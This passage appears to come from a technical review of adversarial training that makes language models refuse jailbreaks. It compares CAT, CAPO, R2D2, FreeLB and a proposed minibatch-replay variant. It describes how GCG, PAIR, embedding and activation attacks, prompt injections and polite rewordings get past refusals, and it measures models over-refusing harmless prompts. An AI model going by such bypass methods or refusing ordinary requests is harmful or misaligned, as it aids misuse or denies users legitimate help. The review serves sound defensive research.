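(The published formula has a minus sign in front of the expectation, which suits DPO's loss but not this one.) With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the trained model under attack should favour the refusal over the harmful answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original model did without an attack. The two models are identical at the start of training, so a successful attack makes h negative. Training raises h to 2, and the loss increases again if h goes higher.

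This fixed target lets CAPO leave out utility data. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that the loss implicitly keeps the model close to the original, which prevents it from learning to refuse every prompt. That seems plausible, but the protection is indirect, because every term in h concerns a harmful prompt and the loss would not measure any change in how the model answers harmless ones.

The frozen copy receives the prompt without the perturbation. When Xhonneux and colleagues gave it the perturbed prompt in a DPO version, training became unstable. They suspect that the probabilities the copy assigns to the refusal on the clean prompt are a better reference because they are already roughly desirable.

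### Counting the passes

The number of forward passes in an R2D2 run is

$$F_{\text{R2D2}}=\big(b_{ut}+2b_{adv}+b_{adv}(B_{GCG}+1)I_A\big)\,I_T$$

The first two terms are the passes for the losses. Each ordinary example needs one, and each harmful prompt needs two, for the toward and away losses. The third term is the attack, which tests B_GCG candidate suffixes at every step and needs one further pass. Backward passes follow the same formula without the factor (B_GCG + 1), because GCG computes only one gradient per step. CAT needs no candidates at all, so its forward and backward counts are equal:

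$$F_{\text{CAT}}=W_{\text{CAT}}=\big(b_{ut}+2b_{adv}+b_{adv}I_A\big)\,I_T$$

CAPO's formula is CAT's without b_ut. Xhonneux and colleagues used these values:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples per batch, b_ut | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmful prompts per batch, b_adv | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Candidates per attack step, B_GCG | 512 | – | – |
| Attack steps, I_A | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Model updates, I_T | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
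| Forward passes | 164,736,000 | 117,000 | 276,480 |
| Backward passes | 896,000 | 117,000 | 276,480 |
| All passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

The 128.5-fold reduction per attack compares R2D2's 2,570 passes (5 × 513 + 5) with the 20 that CAT and CAPO use. The 299-fold reduction over all of training compares R2D2 with CAPO. For CAT, the reduction is 708-fold.

Both totals also reflect R2D2's longer run. Counting repeats, R2D2 trains on 64,000 harmful prompts (32 × 2,000), CAPO on 23,040 and CAT on 6,240. Per harmful prompt, including all loss computations, CAPO needs 108 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT 69 times fewer.

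The count also weights forward and backward passes equally, although a backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation and nearly all of R2D2's passes are forward ones. Counting each backward pass as two forward passes makes the reduction about 86-fold per attack and 200-fold overall for R2D2 against CAPO.

Measured times favour the embedding attack even more. On one A100 GPU, updating Mistral-7B on one batch took 1,567.8 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either of the new methods. At that speed, 2,000 updates of R2D2 would take about 36 days, and 780 updates of CAT about 42 minutes. The 3.2-second figure must be approximate for CAPO, since its batches need five times as many passes as CAT's. The difference is still too large for any of these corrections to change the conclusion that the new methods need far less computation.

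### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Because GCG takes a lot of compute even when used only for testing, they attacked each model with only the first 40 behaviours in HarmBench's test set, so one successful jailbreak changes the attack success rate by 2.5 points. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates in per cent. The last column gives the number of refusals on 40 harmless prompts, calculated from the published percentages.

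| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 5.76 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 4.64 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4.58 | 0 |
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 69.4 | 8.14 | 1 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 67.3 | 7.39 | 14 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 7.53 | 4 |
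| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 54.3 | 6.74 | 0 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 5.81 | 0 |
| | CAPO | 20 | 0 | 7.5 | 54.1 | 5.30 | about 14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 43.2 | 6.27 | 1 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 6.04 | 2 |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 7.28 | 0 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 56.7 | 5.51 | 1 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59.7 | – | 11 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 23 |

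Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. Xhonneux and colleagues plot 0% for CAPO on Gemma under both AutoDAN and PAIR, but their table lists 5% and 12.5%. They also plot 0% for CAT on Zephyr under all three attacks, while a Zephyr row in their table lists 5%, 0% and 10%. That row is labelled CAPO, but it has CAT's utility scores, and the text also gives 10% for CAT under PAIR. R2D2's rate under PAIR is 60% in the table and the plot but 40% in the text. Most of these differences are a few prompts out of 40.

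Resistance to embedding attacks clearly carries over to GCG, which attacks through text. CAT reduced GCG's success rate on all five models, by between 20 and 70 points. The results for PAIR are much less consistent. CAT left PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini at 40% and lowered it on Mistral only from 90% to 77.5%, and later tests with other attacks broke CAT-trained models too. PAIR rewrites the whole request, so the new prompt may lie far outside the small region around the original in which CAT trains. CAPO did much better against PAIR on both of these models, but Mistral trained with CAPO refused about 14 of the 40 harmless prompts, while Mistral trained with CAT refused none.

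Xhonneux and colleagues tried two more attacks. One places 64 examples of compliant answers before the request. It never succeeded against the CAT models they tried it on, but it worked for 17.5% of the behaviours on Phi-3-mini with CAPO and 42.5% on R2D2. The other, an adaptive attack, always succeeded against the original Phi-3-mini but never against its CAT and CAPO versions.

CAPO's preference loss evidently provides very little resistance without the embedding attacks. Training with the loss but no perturbation lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for full CAPO, and raised it by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini.

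An embedding attack with no limit on δ still broke every model tested. The attack was partly a check on the method, because adversarial training sometimes appears to work only because it makes the gradients useless to the attacker. Here the gradients still led to a successful attack. The result also means that CAT and CAPO offer little protection against someone who has the weights and can change the embeddings freely.

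One attack step may be enough. Training Gemma using CAPO with a single step of size ε cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% for ten steps. Its MMLU score fell by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. By the count above, one step needs 3 forward and 3 backward passes per harmful prompt instead of 12 of each, which cuts training computation by a further factor of four. GCG was the only attack tested, and the difference is only four prompts, so this doesn't establish that one step works as well as ten. But there was no sign of the catastrophic overfitting that one-step training can cause in image classifiers.

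Answer quality fell more than the MMLU scores indicate. No model lost more than 3.6 points on MMLU, but CAT lowered Zephyr's MT-Bench score (out of 10) by 1.77, the largest drop. On Mistral, CAPO left MMLU almost unchanged but lowered MT-Bench from 6.74 to 5.30.

### The chat template and the harmless prompts

This gap exists partly because researchers tested safety with the chat template but MMLU without it. The template can change a model's behaviour so much that the two tests effectively measure different models. The researchers also left out the template for ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. ARC is even less informative because it only compares the probabilities of the listed answers and never requires the model to reply. Users can't switch the template on for dangerous questions and off for ordinary ones, so they may never get the good safety score and the good utility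 score together.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the problem while chatting with R2D2. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and the same change of wording got it to answer a request for bomb-making instructions. HarmBench phrases most of its harmful behaviours as commands, so R2D2 had apparently learned to refuse requests phrased that way. This would also explain R2D2's decent score on MT-Bench, which does use the template but whose questions are worded differently.

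They then wrote 40 harmless prompts in HarmBench's commanding style, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake", ran them with the chat template and checked the answers by hand. Models trained with CAT refused between 0 and 14 of the prompts, and those trained with CAPO refused between 0 and about 14. On Zephyr, the only model on which all three methods can be compared, the R2D2 version refused 23, the CAPO version 11 and the CAT version 1.

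With only 40 prompts, only large differences in refusals are meaningful. If the prompts were a random sample, R2D2's true refusal rate would probably lie between 42% and 71%, and a model with no refusals could have a true rate of up to 9%. The difference between R2D2 and CAT on Zephyr is far too big to be chance, but the difference between 1 and 2 refusals on Llama-2 could easily be.

A larger sample of similar prompts would still miss much over-refusal. Nearly all the prompts concern plainly innocent subjects, such as photosynthesis or the rules of soccer. Only a few, like the one about killing a Linux process, contain a word that might sound dangerous. The test therefore detects refusals triggered by the form of a command, but it barely measures how a model handles borderline requests like those in XSTest and OR-Bench, so a model could answer all 40 prompts and still refuse most questions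 about medicines or weapons.

The comparison with R2D2 is also flawed because the two methods had different starting points. Mazeika and colleagues added R2D2 to the first stage of Zephyr's fine-tuning and left out the later DPO stage, and they warned that the resulting model was not exactly comparable to the finished Zephyr. CAT started from the finished Zephyr, so some of the difference in refusals could come from the starting points.

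CAT looks worse on MMLU with the chat template switched on. The original Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 ordinary exam questions, but CAT on Zephyr refused 217, or nearly 4%, even though it had passed the harmless-prompt test almost perfectly. R2D2 refused 308. CAT's other models refused between 5 and 20, and CAPO refused none on Gemma and 2 on Phi-3-mini.

Polite versions of the harmful requests tested whether CAT and CAPO also depended on the wording. Without any further attack, the polite requests succeeded 12.5% of the time against R2D2, 15% against CAT on Mistral and 0% against CAT on Zephyr. On Gemma, the rate was 10% with CAPO and 5% with the original model, a difference of two prompts. The true rates may be higher, since the automatic classifier sometimes labelled harmful answers as safe.

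### Why embedding attacks might carry over to text

Xhonneux and colleagues found that models with a high loss under the embedding attack also had a high loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. A high loss means the attack is failing. But the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO at different values of ε. The correlation also doesn't show why resistance to the two attacks increased together in these models.

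Fu and Wang looked for an explanation in a much simpler model. Each prompt consists of N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a query x_q without an answer. Within a prompt, the same linear rule maps every xᵢ to its yᵢ. Each prompt uses a different rule, so the model has to infer it from the examples. An embedding matrix W first turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ. The model then applies a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information across a prompt.

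Training perturbs the embeddings Wxᵢ by up to ε, as CAT does. The test then perturbs the last M raw examples by up to ρ, as a stand-in for a jailbreak suffix. Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's expected error under this second attack satisfies

$$R\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_{i}\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which W stretches its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. Since ε appears only in the denominator, a larger perturbation of the embeddings in training lowers the bound on the error under an attack on the raw inputs. Fu and Wang take this to be why CAT defends against jailbreaks in text.

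For simplicity, the proof assumes normally distributed inputs and a particular starting point for training, and it replaces the real adversarial loss with an upper bound that is easier to minimise. The attack in the theory is meant to cause any wrong prediction, whereas CAT's attack is meant to produce a particular harmful answer. W in the bound is the matrix after training, so if training with a larger ε makes all the embeddings longer, much of the benefit disappears.

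For a fixed W, the formula for the trained model's prediction shrinks to zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is the theory's equivalent of a model that refuses everything. It is immune to any attack on the examples, but it is useless, and the constant term in the bound allows for its error. The bound therefore supports the claim that a larger ε can increase robustness, but it doesn't show what happens to ordinary answers.

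The experiments on ε are inconclusive because Xhonneux and colleagues describe the results in two contradictory ways. They state that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less useful, but their appendix reports the reverse. There, as ε rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from 14.9 to nearly 0 and MMLU rose from 0 to about 39%. The main CAPO run on Gemma used ε = 0.1 and scored 37.5% on MMLU, which fits the appendix better.

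The bound also suggests a change to CAT. Large singular values increase the numerator and a very small one reduces the denominator, so it should help to make them more equal. Fu and Wang add their spread to CAT's loss as a penalty, and call the result ER-CAT:

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i}\big(\sigma_i(W)-\bar\sigma(W)\big)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value, and β is the weight of the penalty (unrelated to CAPO's β). They trained six models with both methods and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, five times each. To measure utility, they had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, adjusting for answer length. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

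| Model | GCG: CAT / ER-CAT | PAIR: CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 / 16.4 | 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 / 7.6 | 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 / 2.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 / 16.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
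| Gemma-2B | 18.0 / 16.0 | 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

ER-CAT gave much more useful answers than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral but was somewhat less resistant to PAIR. On Llama-2 it was clearly more robust, with almost the same win rate. On Llama-3.1 its win rate was 16 points lower, and it was barely more robust. Training took 9% to 36% longer than with CAT.

It is doubtful whether the penalty caused these differences. Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied β between 0.2 and 1.0 on two models, neither robustness nor utility followed a clear trend. They suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients, which cancels much of the effect of β. Running CAT with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two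 explanations.

The win rates for plain CAT may matter more than the comparison. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the cut-offs to preserve utility. Xhonneux and colleagues' version of Mistral lost far less on MMLU, although the two groups used different releases of the model and applied LoRA to different layers. A win rate doesn't distinguish a needless refusal from a poor answer, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to over-refusal.

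## Minibatch replay and gradient accumulation in language models

CAT and CAPO use more than half of their passes to compute attacks, and they use the gradients from those passes only to update δ. The same passes could also compute gradients for the model's parameters, as in free adversarial training. Minibatch replay applies each parameter gradient immediately, while gradient accumulation adds them up for a later update.

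As of October 2026, no published study appears to use minibatch replay in refusal training against jailbreaks, so its effect on jailbreak resistance and over-refusal is unknown. But researchers have used both minibatch replay and gradient accumulation in language models for other purposes, and one can work out from CAT's loss functions how replay would apply and how much computation it would save.

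### FreeLB: several attack steps, one update

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) brought gradient accumulation to language models by attacking word embeddings. The aim was to make the models more accurate, rather than more secure. On images, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, but earlier studies of text had found that it could raise accuracy. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which assign a label or a score to a text and, like image classifiers, have no way to refuse.

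The name stands for "free large-batch" training. FreeLB handles each minibatch as follows:

1. Add a small random δ to the word embeddings.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives the gradients for θ and δ together.
3. Add the gradient for θ to a running total, without changing θ.
4. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and shrink it if it exceeds the limit ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the minibatch has had K passes, then update θ once with the average gradient.

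With X for the embeddings of the whole text and τ for the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

A batch K times as large, with K differently perturbed copies of every text, would give the same update. The perturbations range from the random start δ₀ to δ_{K−1}, the perturbation after K − 1 attack steps. The published algorithm also computes δ_K but never trains on it. The limit ε applies to the norm of δ as a whole, so the attack can concentrate on a few tokens, whereas CAT limits the change to each token separately.

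Replay would use the same K passes to make K separate updates, and Zhu and colleagues object that this makes its gradients "stale". FreeLB avoids this problem by keeping θ fixed while the attack runs, but loses most of replay's saving in computation. It makes only one update per visit to a minibatch, so it needs about K times as much computation as ordinary training. Compared with PGD training, it saves only the separate pass for the model update, which is one pass in four at K = 3 and one in eleven at K = 10. Zhu and colleagues leave the remaining overhead to future work.

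Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network in every pass, complicates both techniques. If that part changes between passes, each attack step works on a slightly different network. The fine-tuning of RoBERTa uses dropout, so FreeLB keeps the same part switched off for all K passes. This raised accuracy from 87.14% to 88.13% on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. Replay would need the same precaution in a language model with dropout in its LoRA layers.

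### Results on language-understanding tests

On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score from 78.3 to 79.4. It raised RoBERTa-large's score from 88.5 to 88.8 with an ensemble of seven models per task, which was among the best results of 2019. The gains were larger on some small tasks, such as RTE, where median accuracy over five runs rose from 85.61% to 88.13%, although the runs varied by more than a point.

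Zhu and colleagues also ran minibatch replay on RoBERTa-large, with the same step size and number of attack steps. FreeLB scored higher than both replay and PGD training on all eight tasks, though it led by only about 0.1 points on QQP, a duplicate-question task with 364,000 training examples. One of the five replay runs on RTE failed to converge, as did one of the five PGD runs on another task. Replay can therefore train a language model, and it was not obviously less stable than PGD.

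YOPO's extra attack steps through the first layer didn't help either. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the first layer is linear, the extra steps are identical and amount to one larger step. They instead used the first transformer block, which is nonlinear. FreeLB still beat this version of YOPO by about a point on RTE, though the difference seemed to shrink when they increased YOPO's overall step size.

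To measure robustness, Zhu and colleagues attacked the embeddings with 2,000 steps of PGD and recorded how much the loss rose on texts that every model had classified correctly. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the median rise was 0.00061 after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.0128 after PGD training and 0.00014 after FreeLB. FreeLB also had the smallest rise on the other two tasks. Training on several perturbations per text may therefore work better than training only on the last one. However, PGD training made the model less robust than ordinary fine-tuning on CoLA, which suggests that this run may have gone wrong. Zhu and colleagues also did not test attacks made through text in this experiment.

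FreeLB is still used occasionally. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, added it to a classifier that judges whether arguments are logically valid. On a subtask with irrelevant premises, accuracy rose from 97.89% to 99.47%, which would fit a gain of three correct answers on a test of about 190 arguments. An alternative loss term that penalises different outputs for two wordings of the same argument reached the same accuracy with less computation, and the final system did not include FreeLB.

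### Applying replay to CAT

Another low-cost approach to safety training for language models computes no attacks, so it has no inner loop to shorten. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) used it in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* to restore refusals in reasoning models. They removed the neurons most closely tied to reasoning from a copy of the model, which made the copy safer, and then trained the original to imitate the copy's activations on harmful prompts.

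CAT does have one, and its losses happen to suit replay. The following adaptation is a derivation from those losses, not a published or tested method. CAT's attack moves δ to raise log f_θ(ŷ | x + δ), the log-probability of the harmful answer. Its away loss is the same quantity, which training lowers by changing θ. A single backward pass through the away loss therefore gives both the gradient for the model and the gradient for the attack:

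$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{toward}}+L_{\text{away}}+L_{\text{utility}}\big),\qquad \delta\leftarrow\Pi\Big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{away}}\big)\Big)$$

Replay would update both the model's weights and δ, then run the same harmful prompts again with the new δ, m times in all. It would need no separate attack passes. The toward loss still needs its own pass because it uses a different answer.

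CAT's cut-offs would not stop the attack. They shrink the gradient, but the attack uses only the sign of each component, so δ still takes a full step. During the remaining repeats, the attack could keep getting stronger until it pushed the loss back above the cut-off. The model would then resume learning from the harmful prompts.

CAPO could use replay too, because its loss contains the same log-probability of the harmful answer. The training program would have to keep the gradients from the harmful answer and the refusal separate. It would also have to reverse the sign of the harmful answer's gradient whenever the preference measure h rises above its target, since CAPO's loss then pulls that answer's probability back up.

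### How much computation replay would save

Replay removes the attack passes, b_adv·I_A, from CAT's pass count. With u utility examples for every harmful prompt, this cuts computation by a factor of

$$\frac{b_{ut}+2b_{adv}+b_{adv}I_A}{b_{ut}+2b_{adv}}=1+\frac{I_A}{u+2},\qquad u=\frac{b_{ut}}{b_{adv}}$$

The table counts each forward pass together with its backward pass and assumes that every method makes the same number of updates:

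| Utility examples / harmful prompts | Ten attack steps | One attack step | Replay | Saving over ten steps | Saving over one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 104 | 32 | 24 | 4.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 224 / 32 (as in R2D2) | 608 | 320 | 288 | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 54 / 8 (as in CAT) | 150 | 78 | 70 | 2.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0 / 64 (as in CAPO) | 768 | 192 | 128 | 6.0 times | 1.5 times |

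Utility data is CAT's main protection against over-refusal, but the more of it a developer adds to keep the model helpful, the less replay saves.

On image classifiers, replay needed a much lower learning rate than the other methods, so it may need more updates on language models. With CAT's mixture of data, replay's saving over ten attack steps would disappear if it needed more than 2.1 times as many updates.

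Replay has a much smaller advantage over training with a single attack step. With CAT's mixture, it would save only about a tenth of the passes, and a one-step run can use new harmful prompts for every update. In CAPO's small experiment on Gemma, the model trained with one attack step resisted GCG at least as well as the model trained with ten. One-step training was also faster than replay in image classification. A fair test of replay in refusal training would therefore compare it with a one-step run that uses the same number of passes, as well as with the usual ten-step run.

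Gradient accumulation would save little compute. With 8 utility examples and 8 harmful prompts, ten accumulated away passes would replace ten attack passes and one away pass, reducing the total from 104 to 96. Computing the toward loss at every attack step as well would raise the total to 168. Accumulation might still be worthwhile if the model learned more from each update, as FreeLB's results suggest it could, but that would improve training rather than reduce the compute needed for the attack.

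Replay also reduces the variety of the data. With m = 10, CAT's 780 updates would cover only 78 minibatches of harmful prompts, or 624 prompts instead of 6,240 (both figures include repeats in later epochs). The training program could still draw new utility examples for every pass without extra computation, because only the harmful prompts carry a δ.

### Carrying the perturbation to new prompts

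Free adversarial training can carry δ over to the next minibatch of images because all the images have the same size. Prompts differ in length, so a perturbation from a 12-token prompt does not fit a 40-token prompt. Padding it with zeros would fix the size mismatch, but each part of δ is computed for a particular token and would be applied to an unrelated token in the new prompt.

The simplest solution is to restart δ for each minibatch, as FreeLB does. The first of the m updates would then train on prompts with little or no attack. With m = 10 and a start from zero, the model would train on a δ that had taken an average of 4.5 steps, whereas CAT always takes ten. Larger steps could partly compensate but would increase the risk of overshooting.

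Another option is to store a separate δ for each prompt between epochs, as FGSM-PGI does for images. This would take little memory for a small set of harmful prompts. If a model uses 4,096 numbers per token at two bytes each, a 50-token prompt needs about 0.4 megabytes, and a thousand such prompts need about 0.4 gigabytes. The stored δ would be out of date by the next epoch, but a few attack steps might be enough to correct it.

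Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also carried an attack across batches in a language model, but their aim was to find out which parts of the model's weights produce a given output. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter model into thousands of simple components. For any text, only a few components should matter, and switching off any combination of the others should barely change the output. During training, the attack searches for the combination that changes the output most.

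This attack keeps its current solution from one batch to the next and takes three steps per batch. Two of the steps need their own passes, and the third reuses the backward pass that trains the components, as replay does. The solution can carry over because every text is 512 tokens long and the attack acts on parts of the model instead of individual words.

Bushnaq and colleagues call this arrangement computationally efficient "but not principled". Training might trap the attack at a poor local maximum, where it would no longer find damaging combinations, and the training loss would then be low only because the attack was weak. So they evaluate the components with a new attack for each batch and more attack steps. At the end of training, the loss was 0.57 under the attack used in training and 0.93 under the new one. The attacks also differ in how they share a solution within a batch, so carrying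 over the solution may explain only part of the difference. A replay version of CAT would need a similar check with a newly computed δ, since a low loss under the leftover δ could mean that δ had stopped working as an attack.

Attacks written as text avoid the problem of size, because a program can insert the same text into any prompt. R2D2 already reuses stored suffixes this way. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) also reused attacks on a different model. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. While they trained Llama-3.1-8B, another language model searched through 240 candidate injections for each training example, always against the current version of Llama. This run took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They then saved the best injections and used them to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B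 without a new search, which took 7 hours on 8 GPUs.

Training on the stored injections still worked well. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen with three attacks not used in training. The attacks succeeded 93.7%, 90.1% and 94.0% of the time after Qwen was trained on simple injections from fixed templates. With the stored injections and the same loss function, these rates fell to 60.9%, 46.5% and 6.5%. A new loss function lowered them to 13.3%, 12.5% and 1.8%. An attack can therefore be useful in training even when it comes from another model. This is encouraging for replay, where δ comes from a slightly older version of the same model. But written instructions probably transfer more easily than embedding perturbations, which depend on one model's exact parameters.

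### Five and ten attack steps

In replay, m controls both the strength of the attack and the number of consecutive updates on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of attack strength alone in a separate experiment on embedding attacks. They inserted ten extra embeddings into each injected prompt and optimised them for five or ten steps to make Llama follow the injection. They then updated the model once using DPO, with the response to the user's real request as the preferred answer. They reinitialised the embeddings for every example, so their method was not replay.

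The table gives percentages. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval2 compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a reference model:

| Training | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | AlpacaEval2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1 | 46.5 | 82.9 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text injections | 1.8 | 46.7 | 84.4 | 24.0 |
| Random positions, 5 steps | 7.0 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.3 |
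| Random positions, 10 steps | 4.4 | 40.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3 | 45.2 | 83.0 | 18.4 |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2 | 25.9 | 69.7 | 16.9 |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4 | 46.7 | 83.5 | 19.6 |
| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2 | 38.9 | 80.4 | 17.0 |

Ten attack steps gave a lower attack success rate than five at all three positions of the extra embeddings, but also worse answers. Chen and colleagues measured utility in six ways at each position, and 17 of the 18 scores were lower with ten steps. By the pass count used for CAPO, ten steps also need 12 passes per example, compared with 7 for five steps.

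The cause may be the size of the attack rather than the number of steps. Chen and colleagues describe no limit on how far the extra embeddings can move, so ten steps could move them about twice as far as five. In CAT, the perturbation could not grow beyond the limit ε. Testing Chen and colleagues' method with a fixed limit would show whether the additional steps do any harm by themselves.

None of the embedding attacks worked better for training than the fixed text injections in this comparison, and Chen and colleagues went back to attacks in text. But the comparison favoured the fixed injections, because the test used six simple templates similar to those in the training data. Against attacks that adapt to the model, the version of Llama trained on fixed injections failed between 84.6% and 95.1% of the time. The embedding-trained versions might have done better against adaptive attacks,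 which matters because the main reason to use adversarial training is to resist new attacks.

Another difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking is that the model should ignore an injection and complete the user's task, but refuse a jailbreak. The lower utility scores therefore don't show whether more attack steps cause over-refusal.

### Repeated updates on the same refusal

With m = 10, replay would update the model ten times in a row on the same eight prompts, each time towards CAT's one fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that". In image classification, a minibatch usually contains many classes, so a model that shifts towards one label does worse on the others. In CAT, only the utility examples counteract a general shift towards the refusal.

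The model could reduce the toward loss without learning to recognise harm. It could memorise the eight prompts, which would leave it vulnerable to new wordings, or make "Sorry" more likely after every prompt, which would increase over-refusal. CAT's cut-off would limit both effects, but each new δ can push the toward loss back above the cut-off. Momentum could add to the problem, as Zhang and colleagues warned for image classifiers.

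Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, examined what a repeated refusal does to the gradients. Let r be the first token of the refusal to prompt i. The gradient of the loss on that token, taken at the model's last layer, is

$$g_i=W p_i-w_r$$

Here w_r is the vector the model uses to score token r, W contains these vectors for all tokens, and p_i lists the probabilities the model currently assigns to the tokens. If every refusal starts with the same token, every gradient contains the same term −w_r, so the gradients for very different harmful prompts tend to point in similar directions.

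Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 if all the gradients lie along one line and rises as they spread over more directions. For the matrix of correct first tokens, the stable rank has a simple formula:

$$\operatorname{sr}(E_r)=\frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where f_k is the share of refusals that begin with token k. Four equally common openings give a value of 4. CAT's single sentence gives 1, the lowest value possible.

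The experiments used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. In the first, Labunets paired 80 harmful prompts with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 different openings and measured the gradients without training the model. The stable rank of the gradients in the middle and late layers rose with the number of openings. In the second, Labunets fine-tuned the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, again with up to 16 openings. Labunets took the first checkpoint of each run that refused at least 60% of the questions and removed its refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on the prompts it should refuse and on harmless ones. Models trained with more varied openings lost fewer of their refusals.

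This attack requires access to the model's activations, and Labunets used ordinary refusal training without adversarial perturbations or replay. The result may still matter for text jailbreaks, because successful ones also seem to move activations away from a refusal direction. If training on one sentence makes refusal depend heavily on a single direction, such attacks may need to change the activations less. Replay would not make the refusals in CAT any less varied, but it would apply several similar gradients in succession.

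Varying the refusals would be easy to combine with replay. The toward loss requires a new pass at each repeat anyway, so the training program could use a different refusal each time without extra computation. This would make it harder for the model to lower the loss by memorising one sentence. It would not necessarily reduce over-refusal, since a model can learn to refuse harmless requests in many wordings.

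## LAT, ReFAT and smaller attack models: attacks on internal activations

Minibatch replay saves computation by getting more use out of each backward pass. Researchers have also tried attacking the model's internal activations, where a quick calculation can replace the search for an attack, or a smaller copy of the model can run that search.

A transformer sends each token through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each layer adds its output to a running vector for the token, and these vectors make up the residual stream. CAT adds its perturbation δ to the embeddings before the first layer, while an attack on internal activations adds δ to the residual stream deeper in the model.

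Every change to the embeddings changes the residual stream, but not every change to the residual stream can be produced by changing the embeddings. An attack on activations can therefore put the model into states that no prompt could produce. Training against those states might be wasted effort, or it might cover jailbreaks that an embedding attack misses.

### LAT: PGD on hidden activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) runs PGD on the residual stream. Earlier versions only tried to make the right output less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, aimed the attack at a particular harmful answer ŷ, as CAT does. Let h_θ be the layers below the attack and g_θ the layers above it. The objective is

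$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)$$

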